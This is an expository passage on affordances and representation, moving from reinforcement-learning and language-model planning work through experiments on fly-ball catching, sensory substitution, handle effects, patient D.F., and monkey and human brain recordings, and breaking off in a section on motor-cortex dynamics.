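Reinforcement learning is a branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, gave affordances a formal definition for such agents. They begin with an *intent*, which assigns to each state the outcome that an action is supposed to have there. An action is afforded in a state if its actual outcome is close enough to the intended one. Formally, the pair (*s*, *a*) of a state and an action belongs to the set of affordances only if

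*d*(I(*s*), P(·|*s*, *a*)) ≤ ε

where I(*s*) gives the probabilities of the intended outcomes, P gives those of the actual outcomes, *d* measures the difference between them from 0 to 1, and ε is the largest difference allowed.

Suppose the intended outcome of a grasp is that the robot is holding the mug with probability 1. If the grasp works 90 per cent of the time with a narrow mug and 60 per cent of the time with a wide one, the differences between the intended and actual outcomes are 0.1 and 0.4. If ε, the largest difference allowed, is 0.2, the robot counts as able to grasp the narrow mug but not the wide one. A robot with a larger hand might count as able to grasp both.

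As in Gibson's account, affordances under this definition depend on the agent's body but not on what the agent wants. In Khetarpal and colleagues' example, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to an agent that ought to go to sleep. But affordances under this definition also depend on the choice of ε, which has no obvious counterpart in Gibson's theory. The definition treats affordances as part of the agent's relation to its environment, so the agent may estimate them wrongly.

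An agent that knows its affordances can ignore most of the actions it might otherwise consider. It can also use a *partial model*, which makes predictions only for afforded actions. Khetarpal and colleagues prove limits on how much an agent loses by planning this way. If it treats the intended outcomes as the real ones, the loss in value is at most

2εγR / (1 − γ)²

where ε is now the largest total error in the outcome probabilities, R is the largest possible reward at each step, and γ says how much the agent values each later step compared with the one before. If γ is 0.9, R is 1 and ε is 0.01, the loss is at most 1.8, out of a possible total value of 10. For a grip that fails one time in ten, the limit is greater than 10 and guarantees nothing.

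When an agent has to estimate its partial model from data, a smaller set of affordances leaves less to estimate, so the agent needs less experience, but the set may exclude an action that the agent needs. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that the best size for the set depends on how much data the agent has.

### Partial models from language models

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to robots that have many tasks. A robot can pick up an unobstructed block whether its job is to build a tower or clear the table, but only if its hand can reach the block. The action is therefore not afforded from across the room.

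In a newer version of Richens and colleagues' theorem, which Jonathan Richens co-authored, the recovered model covers only the actions in the agent's set of affordances. This fits better with the idea that an agent needs to know only what bears on its own abilities. The new theorem also allows the agent to do badly on a small proportion of tasks.

Planning is easier if a robot considers only the actions its situation affords. If a robot has 20 possible actions and a task requires a particular sequence of five, there are 3.2 million sequences to consider. With four afforded actions, there are 1,024. But if the task needs an action that is not among those four, the robot will never succeed. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore describe a method that occasionally tries actions outside the set.

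One experiment tested partial models on a simulated robot arm that had to move coloured blocks close together. A large language model, a network trained to predict text, predicted the result of each action. One planner considered every action. The other considered only those that a language model had first listed as possible, following instructions such as "a block can be moved only if nothing is on top of it". Each planner could run four simulated searches.

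With three blocks, the planner with the full model, which considered every action, never found a rewarding state and failed to finish within ten steps. The planner with the partial model found one after 2.75 searches on average and finished in five steps. When the researchers supplied a perfect list of possible actions, the planner finished in two steps. The partial-model planner also earned more reward than the full-model planner with five blocks (1.56 versus 0.79) and with seven (0.21 versus −0.84). These are averages over only four runs, and the partial-model planner's seven-block result varied widely.

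The experiment shows that restricting attention to possible actions can make a language model more useful for planning. It does not show that the model itself organises its knowledge around affordances, because the researchers described the robot's basic abilities in the instructions. A separate test shows that planning depends heavily on correct affordances. The researchers gave the planner a perfect simulator but introduced errors into the list of possible actions. Under a tight search budget, the planner failed badly because it was simulating the wrong actions.

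### The dispute over generative models

Active inference has supporters on every side of the argument about representation. Pezzulo and Sims (2021), in *Modelling ourselves*, describe three main readings. Jakob Hohwy holds that the brain uses its generative model to infer the hidden causes of what it senses, so perception depends on rich inner representations. Clark agrees that the model represents, but thinks it represents what matters for action. On enactive readings, such as those of Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, the mathematics describes how an organism stays in balance with its surroundings, which requires no inner description of the world.

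Pezzulo and Sims think people disagree because they start with different ideas of representation. Some ask whether an internal state is separate from what it represents, some whether its structure matches something outside, some what its content is, and some whether it can be used when the thing is absent. For the simulated bacterium, these questions have different answers. Its probabilities are inside the agent and partly match the effects of its actions. Their content is those effects rather than the layout of the environment. The agent uses them to anticipate the next step, but it cannot plan a route to a source it no longer senses.

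*Having* a model also differs from *being* one. Pezzulo and Sims give the example of robots that can walk down a slope with no controller, because the shape of their legs suits the effects of gravity. One could say that such a body is a model of its environment, much as Conant and Ashby said of every good regulator, but it does not contain a model that it could consult.

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, showed that a system needs little to fit the mathematics of active inference. They used it to write equations for Watt's governor, with a generative model of the steam engine and processes corresponding to perception and action. Under this description, the governor reduces prediction errors, as the theory says a brain does. They conclude that such a model may be only an observer's implicit description. They also worry that if almost any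 system fits the theory, saying that the brain fits it explains little about cognition. They still consider the framework useful for building models.

This is a serious problem for anyone who infers representations from the equations alone, but less so for someone who has independent evidence of what is inside the system. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) accepts that the governor only *is* a model, but argues that brains may *have* one. We are justified in saying they do if the hypothesis leads to new, testable predictions. For example, a brain that has a model of what would happen after an action it does not take may be able to imagine that action or plan around it. Describing the governor as a model of the engine leads to no comparable predictions.

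Constant, Clark and Friston (2021), in *Representation Wars*, argue that representational and non-representational accounts can be reconciled because, under active inference, the same brain can contain both kinds of process. They count a process as representational if it is about something and has satisfaction conditions. In their representational pathway, the brain estimates the hidden causes of its sensations and uses these estimates to predict what would follow from different plans. For example, someone approaching a road must work out whether a patch of red is a traffic light or a jacket before deciding whether to cross. A practised response that went straight from a familiar cue to an action, without estimating any hidden cause, would be an obvious candidate for a non-representational process.

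The proposal makes the dispute more manageable by allowing different answers for different abilities. But the argument for the representational half is incomplete. Constant and colleagues say that the brain's estimates have satisfaction conditions because they can be closer to or further from the true probabilities of the hidden causes. In the equation for free energy, however, those "true" probabilities come from the agent's own generative model, so an estimate can match them perfectly even when the model is wrong. For instance, the stuck bacterium's conclusion about running is false, even though it is exactly the one its model supports.

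A better argument would compare the model with the world. The simulated bacterium's probability for the effect of running is wrong, because running actually keeps it facing up the gradient. We know which number in the simulation stands for that probability because Tschantz and colleagues wrote the program. For a brain, someone has to find a state that plays the same role, and a radical enactivist will ask what makes that state a prediction rather than a readiness to tumble. Constant and colleagues assume that active inference is the right theory of the brain, so they do not offer independent evidence that brains contain such states.

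## Experiments on how people perceive and act

Psychologists usually have only people's behaviour to go on, whereas programmers can read the states inside a simulated bacterium. Psychologists can change what people see, or how what they see depends on their movements, and work out which information they use. A traditional representationalist expects people to act on an inner description of the scene that could serve many purposes. A defender of pragmatic representations expects states specialised for the action, which may differ from what the person consciously sees. A sensorimotor theorist expects people to rely on lawful relations between movement and sensory input.

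### Running to catch a fly ball

In 1968 Seville Chapman proposed a way for a baseball outfielder to reach a high ball without working out where it will land. The fielder watches the tangent of the ball's angle above the horizontal. Ignoring air resistance, the tangent rises at a constant rate if the ball will land where the fielder is standing.

Suppose a ball starts 40 metres from a fielder and stays in the air for three seconds. If it is going to land at the fielder's feet, the tangent of its angle of elevation, as seen by the fielder, rises by 0.37 in each of the first two seconds. If it is going to land five metres behind the fielder, the tangent rises by 0.39 in the first second and 0.59 in the next. If it is going to land five metres in front, the tangent rises by 0.35 and then 0.24. A fielder who runs back when the rise speeds up and forward when it slows down will arrive in time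 for the catch. Psychologists call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation.

In 1995, Michael McBeath and colleagues proposed a rival strategy, in which the fielder runs so that the ball's image follows a straight line instead of a curve. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* points out that neither strategy requires the fielder to predict the ball's future position, so a sensorimotor theorist would accept either. In the traditional account, the fielder uses an early view of the ball and some knowledge of physics to predict the landing point, and then runs there.

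All three accounts predict much the same path for an ordinary ball. Brown University (2010) describes how Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren used virtual reality to distinguish between them. Eight baseball players and four softball players wore headsets and chased simulated balls around a 40-by-40-foot room. Some balls followed physically impossible paths, so a player who relied on the laws of physics should have run to the wrong place. Instead, the players ran forwards and backwards as needed to cancel the ball's optical acceleration. *Paradoxical popups* (2008) reports that this is the only strategy with experimental support for balls hit straight at the fielder. The strategy also fits the way dogs chase Frisbees.

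These results are strong evidence against fielders predicting the landing point once and running to it, but fielders might keep revising a prediction throughout the flight. *The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) developed a model of this kind that uses the ball's true size and the strength of gravity. A football 0.22 metres wide that takes up 0.0055 radians of the visual field must be 40 metres away. If its angle of elevation is increasing by 0.43 radians a second at that distance, it is rising at about 17.2 metres a second. Gravity will stop the rise after 1.75 seconds, so the ball will be back at eye level after 3.5 seconds. The model uses this time and the estimated landing point to calculate how fast the fielder must run. For example, a fielder three metres from the landing point with two seconds left must average 1.5 metres a second.

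Aguado and López-Moliner tested the model by making simulated gravity 10 per cent stronger or weaker than normal. They analysed the movements of 11 people, who each completed 900 trials. The ball landed three metres from the starting point and vanished for the last tenth of its flight. The participants had to walk to where they thought it would land and press a button when they thought it was back at eye level.

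In stronger gravity, people's paths curved more when the ball was going to land in front of them and less when it was going to land behind. The predictive model reproduced this pattern, but a model based on cancelling acceleration, with an added rule for sideways movement, did not, even when Aguado and López-Moliner gave it more adjustable parameters. The best fit came from assuming that people used a mixture of 19 per cent normal gravity and 81 per cent simulated gravity. With gravity 10 per cent too strong, someone using that mixture would expect a 3.5-second flight to last about 3.56 seconds, while someone relying entirely on normal gravity would expect 3.85 seconds. When people judged the timing after the ball had vanished, they seemed to give normal gravity more weight, about half.

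This looks like a misrepresentation of how much time is left, and because the model turns that time into a running speed, a defender of pragmatic representations can count the result as support. However, Aguado and López-Moliner lean towards the more cautious view that gravity constrains how the visual system performs and the brain need not represent it. They also note that without altered gravity, their model and acceleration cancelling make almost identical predictions, so Fink and colleagues' results don't contradict theirs. Their participants never had to catch anything and got no feedback, which may have encouraged them to guess ahead more than a real fielder would.

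A 2016 model gives another reason not to infer the mechanism from a fielder's path. The model, discussed in *Computational elements of natural vision* (Rothkopf and Hayhoe, 2025), gives the fielder uncertain beliefs about the positions and speeds of the ball and the fielder's own body, and chooses the movements most likely to lead to a catch. Given enough time to watch the ball, it cancels the optical acceleration and keeps the optical path straight, although it neither measures nor represents the angles involved. A path that fits Chapman's rule could therefore come from a fielder who uses the rule and has no beliefs about where the ball is, or from one who acts on such beliefs without using the rule.

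One argument for prediction is based on delays in the nervous system. If signals take 200 milliseconds to affect movement, a ball travelling at 13 metres a second moves 2.6 metres in the meantime. *Predictive and Reactive Control During Interception* argues that people must therefore extrapolate the target's motion as well as react to it. But Bingham (2021), in *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control*, shows that a model of reaching that uses visual information about time instead of distance can stay stable despite such delays, without an internal model.

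The fielder's sense of whether the ball is catchable is perhaps the best candidate here for a pragmatic representation. Catchability is an affordance that depends on how fast the fielder can run. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) asked whether Chapman's acceleration-cancelling strategy could also explain these judgments, and concluded that it could not. Like the walker who passes the rotten log, a fielder who lets a catchable ball drop seems to have been wrong about something, and a sensorimotor theorist who relies on Chapman's strategy still has to explain that mistake.

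### Feeling what a camera sees, and which way is north

In the late 1960s the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita built a device that converted the picture from a television camera into a pattern of vibrations on a blind person's back. With practice, users learned to recognise objects. Those who moved the camera themselves began to experience the objects as in front of them, rather than feeling only vibrations on their skin.

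O'Regan and Noë's theory of sensorimotor contingencies would predict this result. When the user turns the camera, the pattern on the skin shifts much as a retinal image does when the eyes turn, so on their account it should come to feel somewhat like seeing. A traditional representationalist can explain the same result by saying that the brain learned to build its usual description of a scene from a new kind of input. Moving the camera would help because it lets the brain distinguish changes caused by the user from changes in the scene. The users' success is consistent with both accounts, which disagree about whether using the laws that relate movement to sensation is part of the experience or only a way of learning to have it.

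Sensory substitution replaces a missing sense, but researchers at Osnabrück have tried to add a new one. Their feelSpace belt contains a compass and a ring of small motors, and the motor closest to north vibrates. If the wearer turns right, the vibration moves left around the waist. *Design of embodied interfaces for engaging spatial cognition* reports that after several weeks people stopped noticing the vibration, but it still informed their sense of direction. In one study, the belt helped blind wearers point back to the start of a complicated path. *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations* quotes some sighted wearers who had a strong feeling of "never getting lost again".

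*Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* describes a direct test of the sensorimotor theory. People trained with the belt for seven weeks in their everyday surroundings, while researchers recorded their brain activity during sleep and in a scanner. Early in the training, their sleep changed in a way compatible with learning a new skill. The scans showed activity in sensory areas, higher motor areas and areas involved in navigation. The theory predicts changes in sensorimotor systems, but so does almost any theory on which people learn to use a signal while moving around. The activity in navigation areas would also be expected if wearers were improving an inner map.

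Tests of what the wearers learned are more informative. In *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation*, people who had trained with the belt explored a virtual town. The belt improved their knowledge of compass directions and of how places lie in relation to one another (survey knowledge). It helped less with knowing which way to go from one place to the next (route knowledge). The benefits varied greatly from person to person.

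If the belt mainly taught people what to do at each point, one might expect route knowledge to benefit most. The result therefore fits the traditional picture slightly better than the idea that wearers gained only practical representations of where to turn. But north is the same everywhere in a town, so knowing it helps more with relating distant places than with remembering a series of turns. A sensorimotor theorist can add that pointing to a distant place is also a skill. A better test would be to take the belt away once people had learned a town. They should still be able to use a map they had built with it, whereas a skill that depended on the vibrations should get much worse.

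### Handles and hands

If Gibson was right about affordances, seeing a mug might prepare the hand to grasp it even when the task has nothing to do with grasping. Tucker and Ellis tested this in *On the relations between seen objects and components of potential actions* (1998). They showed people photographs of graspable objects, such as frying pans, and asked them to decide as fast as possible whether each object was upright or upside down. People answered by pressing one key with the left hand or another with the right, and they were faster when the handle was on the same side as the hand they had to use.

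Tucker and Ellis concluded that seeing an object automatically activates parts of the actions it makes possible, and that an intention to act then draws on motor representations that already exist. This conclusion would suit a defender of pragmatic representations. A traditional representationalist might expect vision to produce a description of the object before an action is chosen. The side an object's handle is on should then make no difference, except perhaps by drawing attention to that side.

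The effect is small. *A meta-analysis of the object-based compatibility effect* (2019) combined 88 results from 2,359 people and estimated an effect size of 0.106, or roughly 10 milliseconds. For comparison, people's average response times in a recent version of the task had a standard deviation of about 80 milliseconds. Many experiments have found no effect. In *Corrigendum*, Scerrati, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2021) list null and reversed results, including one from 54 people who judged the colour of beer mugs and teapots.

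For *Is there a lower visual field advantage for object affordances?* (2024), Warman, Clark and colleagues fixed their methods and analyses before collecting data. In their first experiment, 68 people kept their eyes on the centre of the screen and judged whether objects were upright. The average response took 623 milliseconds whether or not the handle was on the side of the responding hand. A statistical test indicated that any real effect was smaller than the average effect in the meta-analysis. When the same people judged colour instead, they were, if anything, about 5 milliseconds slower with the handle on the side of the responding hand.

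In a second experiment, another 68 people looked at a point above or below the object. When they looked above it, so that the object was in the lower half of their visual field, they responded in 636 milliseconds if the handle matched the hand and 650 if it did not, and they made fewer errors when it matched. When they looked below the object, there was no reliable difference. Warman and colleagues had predicted an advantage for the lower half, because people handle most things there, but they had not expected the effect to be missing when people looked straight at the object. They suggest that stopping people from moving their eyes may have made the objects harder to recognise.

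The main rival explanation is that the handle matters only because it sticks out. People respond faster to anything on the same side as the response, even a coloured dot. Psychologists call this the Simon effect. Separating the two explanations requires an object whose most prominent part is not its handle. In one experiment with teapot silhouettes, people were faster when the spout was on the side of the responding hand.

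Shaikh, Binkofski and Pellicano (2025), in *Location Coding of Tool-Object Pairs Based on Perceptual Grouping*, placed a cream jug or hammer in the centre of the screen and a cup, glass or nail to one side. Some of the 44 participants judged whether the two objects belonged to the same category, and the others judged whether they were correctly aligned for use. Responses on the side of the second object took 561 milliseconds on average, and responses on the other side took 567. The side of the tool's handle did not produce this difference. The difference was statistically significant only for the participants who judged alignment, but it supports the spatial explanation.

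But the spatial explanation does not fit every result. Warman and colleagues describe an experiment in which an object appeared either in front of a transparent screen or behind it. The object's handle affected responses only when the object was in front, where a person could have grasped it, although the handle stuck out just as far in both cases. Other experiments have found the usual effect when people respond by reaching and grasping, but a reversed effect when they press keys. Both spatial position and readiness to grasp may contribute, depending on the task.

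Even a reliable handle effect would be weak evidence that internal states represent the mug as graspable, because a sensorimotor theorist can attribute the effect to habits of grasping. The absence of an effect would not refute Nanay either, since people can press a key without knowing where the handle is.

### Posting a card through a slot one cannot describe

Carbon monoxide poisoning damaged the brain of a patient known as D.F., leaving her unable to recognise shapes, objects or faces by sight. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes the experiments that made her famous. David Milner and colleagues showed her a disc with a large slot in it, which they turned to different angles. When they asked her how the slot was oriented, her answers bore little or no relation to its real angle. But she had no difficulty putting her hand or a card through it when asked. Her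 hand began to turn the right way as soon as it left the starting position, so she was not just feeling for the edges.

Melvyn Goodale, Milner and colleagues tested whether D.F. could see the slot's angle and only had trouble putting it into words. They asked her to hold a card in place and turn it to match the slot. She failed, although she could post the same card accurately. She could also adjust her grip to the shape of an object she was about to pick up.

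People with optic ataxia, the disorder Omoge cited against Nanay, show roughly the reverse pattern. *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions* explains that they can fluently describe what they see but have severe difficulty acting on it. They usually have damage to the posterior parietal cortex, near the top and back of the brain, which is part of the *dorsal stream* of visual processing. D.F.'s main damage is in the *ventral stream*, along the lower part of the brain. Goodale and Milner proposed that the ventral stream supports conscious perception and the dorsal stream controls actions.

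D.F.'s abilities are hard to explain if people use a single inner description of a scene for everything. If her description lacked the slot's angle, she should be unable to post a card through the slot as well as unable to report the angle. Nanay's account explains her abilities much better, because it allows an unconscious state to represent the angle only to guide the hand. In Baker and colleagues' terms, D.F.'s brain carries information about the angle in a form that she can use for reaching but not for describing or matching. A traditional representationalist can still accept two descriptions, one of them unconscious.

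D.F. poses a different problem for the sensorimotor theory, which holds that seeing consists in mastering how sensory input changes with movement. She seems to have enough mastery to post the card, yet she cannot see the slot's angle. A sensorimotor theorist can reply that seeing also requires being able to use that mastery in thinking and planning, which D.F. cannot do. This reply is reasonable, but it means that skilled movement alone is not enough for seeing. Radical enactivists have less to explain, because the smooth turning of D.F.'s hand looks like the contentless coupling they describe. Goodale and colleagues also found in 1994 that her grip no longer fitted an object if she had to wait two seconds after it disappeared from view. This suggests that whatever guides her hand cannot stand in for an absent object for long, which Gallagher thinks a representation must be able to do.

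Later work has made the contrast between D.F. and optic ataxia less clear. Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, report that she reaches and grasps poorly when the target is away from the centre of her vision, as is typical of optic ataxia. They offer two explanations. Some visually guided movements may require an intact ventral stream, in which case the two streams are less independent than Goodale and Milner proposed. Or D.F. may have optic ataxia as well, since she also has a small lesion in her left posterior parietal cortex. Hesse, Ball and Schenk (2014), in *Pointing in Visual Periphery*, add that the grey matter in her dorsal stream is thinner than normal on both sides.

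If D.F. has damage to both streams, her successful posting cannot show what an undamaged dorsal stream does by itself. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, still regard her grasping as key evidence for their theory. The disagreement is mainly about which parts of the brain guide her movements. On either view, D.F.'s ability to post the card shows that visual information can guide a movement without being available for report, but a radical enactivist and a defender of pragmatic representations can both accept that.

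## Recordings from brain areas that guide action

D.F.'s accurate posting shows that visual information guides her hand, but not what form the information takes in her brain. Neuroscientists can record from single neurons in the areas of a monkey's brain that connect vision with movement. Some of these neurons respond to the mere sight of an object much as they do when the monkey picks it up. Researchers often cite these neurons as evidence that brains represent affordances.

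### Neurons that respond to graspable objects

Area F5, in the lower part of the premotor cortex, receives visual information from the anterior intraparietal area (AIP) in the parietal cortex. In 1997 Murata and colleagues described neurons in F5 that fire both when a monkey grasps an object and when it only looks at one. *Activity in ventral premotor cortex is modulated by vision of own hand* explains that neuroscientists now call these canonical neurons to distinguish them from the area's better-known mirror neurons, which fire when a monkey performs an act or sees someone else perform it.

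AIP contains similar neurons. *Cortical processing of object affordances for self and others' action* describes experiments in which monkeys grasped objects of various shapes and sizes in the light, grasped them in the dark, or looked at them without grasping. Many neurons that responded to the sight of an object preferred the same objects whether the monkey grasped them or only looked. Some also fired during grasping in the dark, though more weakly.

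A neuron that fires at the sight of a ring might be responding to the ring's shape or to the grip that suits it. To tell which, experimenters need objects that differ in shape but are gripped the same way, or the reverse. *Continuous decoding of grasping tasks for a prospective implantable cortical neuroprosthesis* lists suitable objects from recordings in F5. The monkeys used the same side grip for a cube, a sphere and a cone, but they picked up a small sphere with a side grip and a large one with the whole hand. A neuron that responds only to shape should fire differently for the cube and the sphere but the same for both sizes of sphere, while a neuron that responds only to grip should do the opposite.

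According to *Effect of viewing distance on object responses*, several researchers who compared the two areas concluded that AIP describes the object visually, while F5 represents it in terms of the grip it requires. If they are right, the brain contains both something like the traditional description of an object and something like a pragmatic representation, and uses the first to produce the second.

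The firing of F5 neurons also seems to depend on what a movement achieves. *Grasping actions and social interaction* reports that a typical grasping neuron fires when the monkey moves its fingers to grasp an object, but not when it makes similar movements to scratch itself. Some of these neurons fire whether the monkey takes the object with its right hand, its left hand or its mouth. Ward requires this sort of flexibility of a state that represents an outcome. By contrast, *Learning to grasp and extract affordances* notes that a neuron in the primary motor cortex, the next stage towards the muscles, may be active in different phases of different grasps.

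The evidence that F5 neurons register affordances is less clear for distance. If they represented what the monkey could grasp from where it sat, they should respond more strongly to nearby objects. *Effect of viewing distance on object responses* tested this prediction in the rear part of F5 and found that unexpectedly many neurons responded more strongly to the far object. But the far object was only 56 centimetres away, which may not have been far enough to weaken the responses. An earlier brain-imaging study that placed far objects 150 centimetres away had found stronger responses to near ones. In the F5 recordings, the neurons that responded more strongly to near objects were also more active around the time the monkey lifted the object, so they may have more to do with carrying out the movement.

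An enactivist could say that a monkey looking at a ring is simply getting ready to grasp it, and that canonical neurons are part of this readiness. The recordings are compatible with that. But the readiness is specific to a type of grip and occurs even when the monkey does not grasp anything, so the enactivist has to treat it as more than the early part of a movement.

### Preparing two reaches at once

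The neuroscientist Paul Cisek's affordance competition hypothesis gives such readiness a larger role. It holds that the brain begins to prepare several available actions at the same time, in connected areas of the parietal and premotor cortex, and that the groups of neurons that specify these actions compete until one prevails. One advantage, which *Hand choice is unaffected by high frequency continuous theta burst* points out, is that the effort each movement would take can influence the choice directly. Cisek and Kalaska (2010), in *Neural Mechanisms for Interacting with a World Full of Action Choices*, argue against the traditional division of the brain's work into separate perceptual, cognitive and motor stages, in which the brain first works out what is there, then decides what to do, and only then plans the movement.

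Cisek and Kalaska tested the idea in *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex* (2005). They showed monkeys two possible reach targets, and later gave a cue that identified the correct one without pointing to its location. Each neuron in the dorsal premotor cortex, above F5, typically fires most when the monkey is about to reach in one direction, called its preferred direction. While both targets were still possible, 43 per cent of the relevant neurons fired if either target was near their preferred direction. Together, the neurons gave two sustained signals, one for each reach. After the cue, their activity reflected the monkey's choice.

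This would be important evidence for pragmatic representations. A signal for a reach that the monkey may never make looks like a representation of a possible action. If the brain prepared only the reach it was going to make, the activity could be just the start of that reach.

The behaviour of people in similar experiments does not settle whether the brain prepares both reaches. When people must start reaching before they know which of two targets is correct, they often aim between them, in the average direction according to Flanagan Lab's *Decision-making in action*. This would be expected if the brain blended two plans, but a person with only one plan might also aim for the middle, because it is a sensible place to be when either target could turn out to be correct.

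### One plan at a time

Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, suspected that the two signals came from averaging. Earlier researchers had recorded one neuron at a time and averaged its firing over many trials. If a monkey planned to go left on some trials and right on others, the average would contain traces of both plans even though the monkey never had both at once.

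Cisek and Kalaska had checked for random guessing of this kind, but not for guessing that favours one target. Suppose a neuron that prefers rightward reaches fires 35 times a second when the monkey plans to reach right, 20 times when it plans to reach up or down, and 5 times when it plans to reach left. The monkey now sees one target on the left and one on the right. If it picks one at random, the neuron fires more than 20 times a second on about half the trials. If it holds both plans, the neuron should exceed 20 on most trials, which Cisek and Kalaska took as a sign of two plans. But a monkey that makes only one plan per trial will produce the same pattern if it plans to reach right on nine trials out of ten. Neurons that prefer left would be quiet on most of these trials, but the check tends to exclude them, because it includes only neurons whose activity on two-target trials is highest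 along their preferred axis.

Dekleva and colleagues therefore recorded from more than 100 neurons at once in each of two monkeys, which let them estimate the plan on a single trial. The monkeys moved a cursor with a handle. Two targets appeared on opposite sides of the centre for about a second, then vanished for a quarter to half a second. One reappeared as the cue, and the monkey then had to wait for a signal to move. Other trials had only one target throughout.

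Dekleva and colleagues used the one-target trials to find the activity pattern for each direction. They then measured how close activity during the blank-screen period of two-target trials came to each target's pattern. They used these distances to calculate an index that runs from 0, for a single clear plan, to 1, for activity that resembles both plans. The table gives the share of the activity that scored above 0.2.

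| Activity while the targets were hidden | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| One target had appeared | 3% | 1% |
| Two targets had appeared | 6% | 3% |
| Simulated brain holding two plans | 84% | 87% |

Dekleva and colleagues also seemed to find two plans when they averaged the same recordings in the older way, but the single-trial results suggest there was only one.

The plans also predicted what the monkeys did. On some trials the monkey had to guess without a cue, and its neural activity during the blank screen usually predicted its choice. In one session, 88 per cent of the activity before the cue on left–right trials indicated a rightward plan, and the monkey went right on 11 of the 16 left–right trials without a cue. The monkeys reacted faster when they had a strong plan for the correct target before the cue. They chose the wrong target on 16 and 27 per cent of the cued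 trials, and in more than 90 per cent of these errors they had either stuck to their first plan or gone back to it.

These results count against the idea that the dorsal premotor cortex always prepares every available reach. Dekleva and colleagues do not claim that it never prepares two. Their task was easier than earlier ones, with no rule to memorise and little time pressure, and their monkeys may have used a simpler strategy. Monkeys with much more training might also develop activity that combines two plans.

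The results have not ended the affordance competition hypothesis either. *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* reports that people take longer to start moving when they choose between two targets than when they reach for one, but find it easier to stop. It proposes that two partly prepared actions weaken each other. That fits the hypothesis, but reaction times alone cannot show that both plans exist at once, because a person who sometimes prepares the wrong reach and has to switch would also be slow. In *Hand choice is unaffected by high frequency continuous theta burst*, researchers applied magnetic pulses to people's posterior parietal cortex, one of the areas where the competition is thought to occur, and found no change in which hand they chose. This null result is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the pulses may not have disrupted the right neurons.

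Even a single plan can be a representation. In the one-target trials, Dekleva and colleagues correctly identified the coming reach 97 or 98 per cent of the time while the screen was blank, so the plan did not depend on the monkey still seeing the target. This is at least a brief form of the decoupling that Gallagher thought motor control lacked. But the plan's content seems to be directive. A monkey that planned to reach right before it knew which target was correct was guessing, and if the answer turned out to be left, its plan was unsuitable rather than false.

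### Ways through a scene

Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people, so most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen across small volumes of brain tissue. In 2017 Michael Bonner and Russell Epstein used it to study *navigational affordances*, the routes a person could walk through a scene. They found that activity patterns in several visual areas reflected these routes in pictured scenes. The effect was strongest in the occipital place area, a region towards the back of the brain that responds more to scenes than to other images.

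Patai and Spiers (2017) illustrate the result with three photographs. A staircase in a Barcelona park and a cornfield in Alabama look nothing alike, but each has two paths through it. A tunnel in Budapest has only one, although its photograph is more visually complex than the cornfield's. If the occipital place area responds to routes, the staircase and the cornfield should produce activity more similar to each other's than to the tunnel's.

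Other evidence connects the area with finding a way through a scene. Kamps, Chen and Kanwisher (2025) describe an experiment in which the area responded more when people said how they would walk through a scene than when they said what kind of scene it was. The parahippocampal place area, another region that responds to scenes, showed the opposite pattern.

Bartnik and colleagues (2025), in *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior*, asked people which of six ways of moving, including walking, swimming and climbing, were possible in photographs of indoor and outdoor places. They then used representational similarity analysis to compare these answers with fMRI recordings. For example, a mountain lake and an indoor pool contain different objects and materials, but a person could swim in both. If the visual cortex represents ways of moving, the two pictures should produce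 more similar activity there than their other features would explain.

Bartnik and colleagues found such similarities in the areas that respond to scenes. The objects, surface materials and type of place in the pictures did not account for them, and neither did the task people were doing in the scanner. The last result fits Gibson's view that affordances do not depend on what the perceiver currently wants. However, earlier researchers who asked about a much broader range of actions had found that affordances mattered to people's judgments of scenes but had found little sign of them in these brain areas.

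Bartnik and colleagues also tested artificial vision networks trained to classify objects or scenes, or to do other visual tasks, and standard networks did not match the human data well. The networks' internal states corresponded less closely to the ways of moving, both in people's answers and in their brain activity, than to the objects in the pictures. Training networks directly on the affordances, or using language-model descriptions that focused on them, brought the networks closer to people's answers, but none matched them fully. In the University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025), Iris Groen, one of the researchers, says the gap matters in practice because a self-driving car needs to distinguish a bike path from a driveway.

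The mismatch suggests that learning to name things does not by itself produce the organisation found in the human visual cortex. The networks may still have had the information, though. If a network's states contained enough information to work out that a lake is swimmable but were arranged mainly by other features, a comparison of overall similarity would give a low score.

These studies may also not show affordances in Gibson's sense, which depend on the perceiver's body and abilities. A lake affords swimming to someone who can swim. If the visual cortex represents what the perceiver can do, pictures of lakes should produce different activity patterns in swimmers and non-swimmers. If the patterns are the same, the content would be better described as "open water" than as "swimmable".

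A related effect may occur for possibilities that are not visible. *Action information is integrated into entorhinal representations of conceptual space* reports that patterns in the right entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation and memory, were more similar for abstract states that allowed similar actions. The effect was modest and did not appear in the left entorhinal cortex.

### Tuning and rotation in the motor cortex

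Researchers who study the motor cortex disagree about whether "represents" is a helpful word even for neurons that plainly help to produce movement. On the older view, each neuron's firing rate depends on features of the movement, such as its direction or speed. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), write this as

*r*ₙ(*t*) = *f*ₙ(param₁(*t*), param₂(*t*), …)

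where *r*ₙ(*t*) is the firing rate of neuron *n* at time *t*, and the parameters are things like the hand's velocity or the target's position. The difficulty is that neurons' responses are complicated and change during a single reach, and researchers had argued for decades about which parameters they encode.

The alternative is to treat the motor cortex as a dynamical system, whose present state largely determines what it does next:

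d**r**/dt = *f*(**r**(*t*)) + **u**(*t*)

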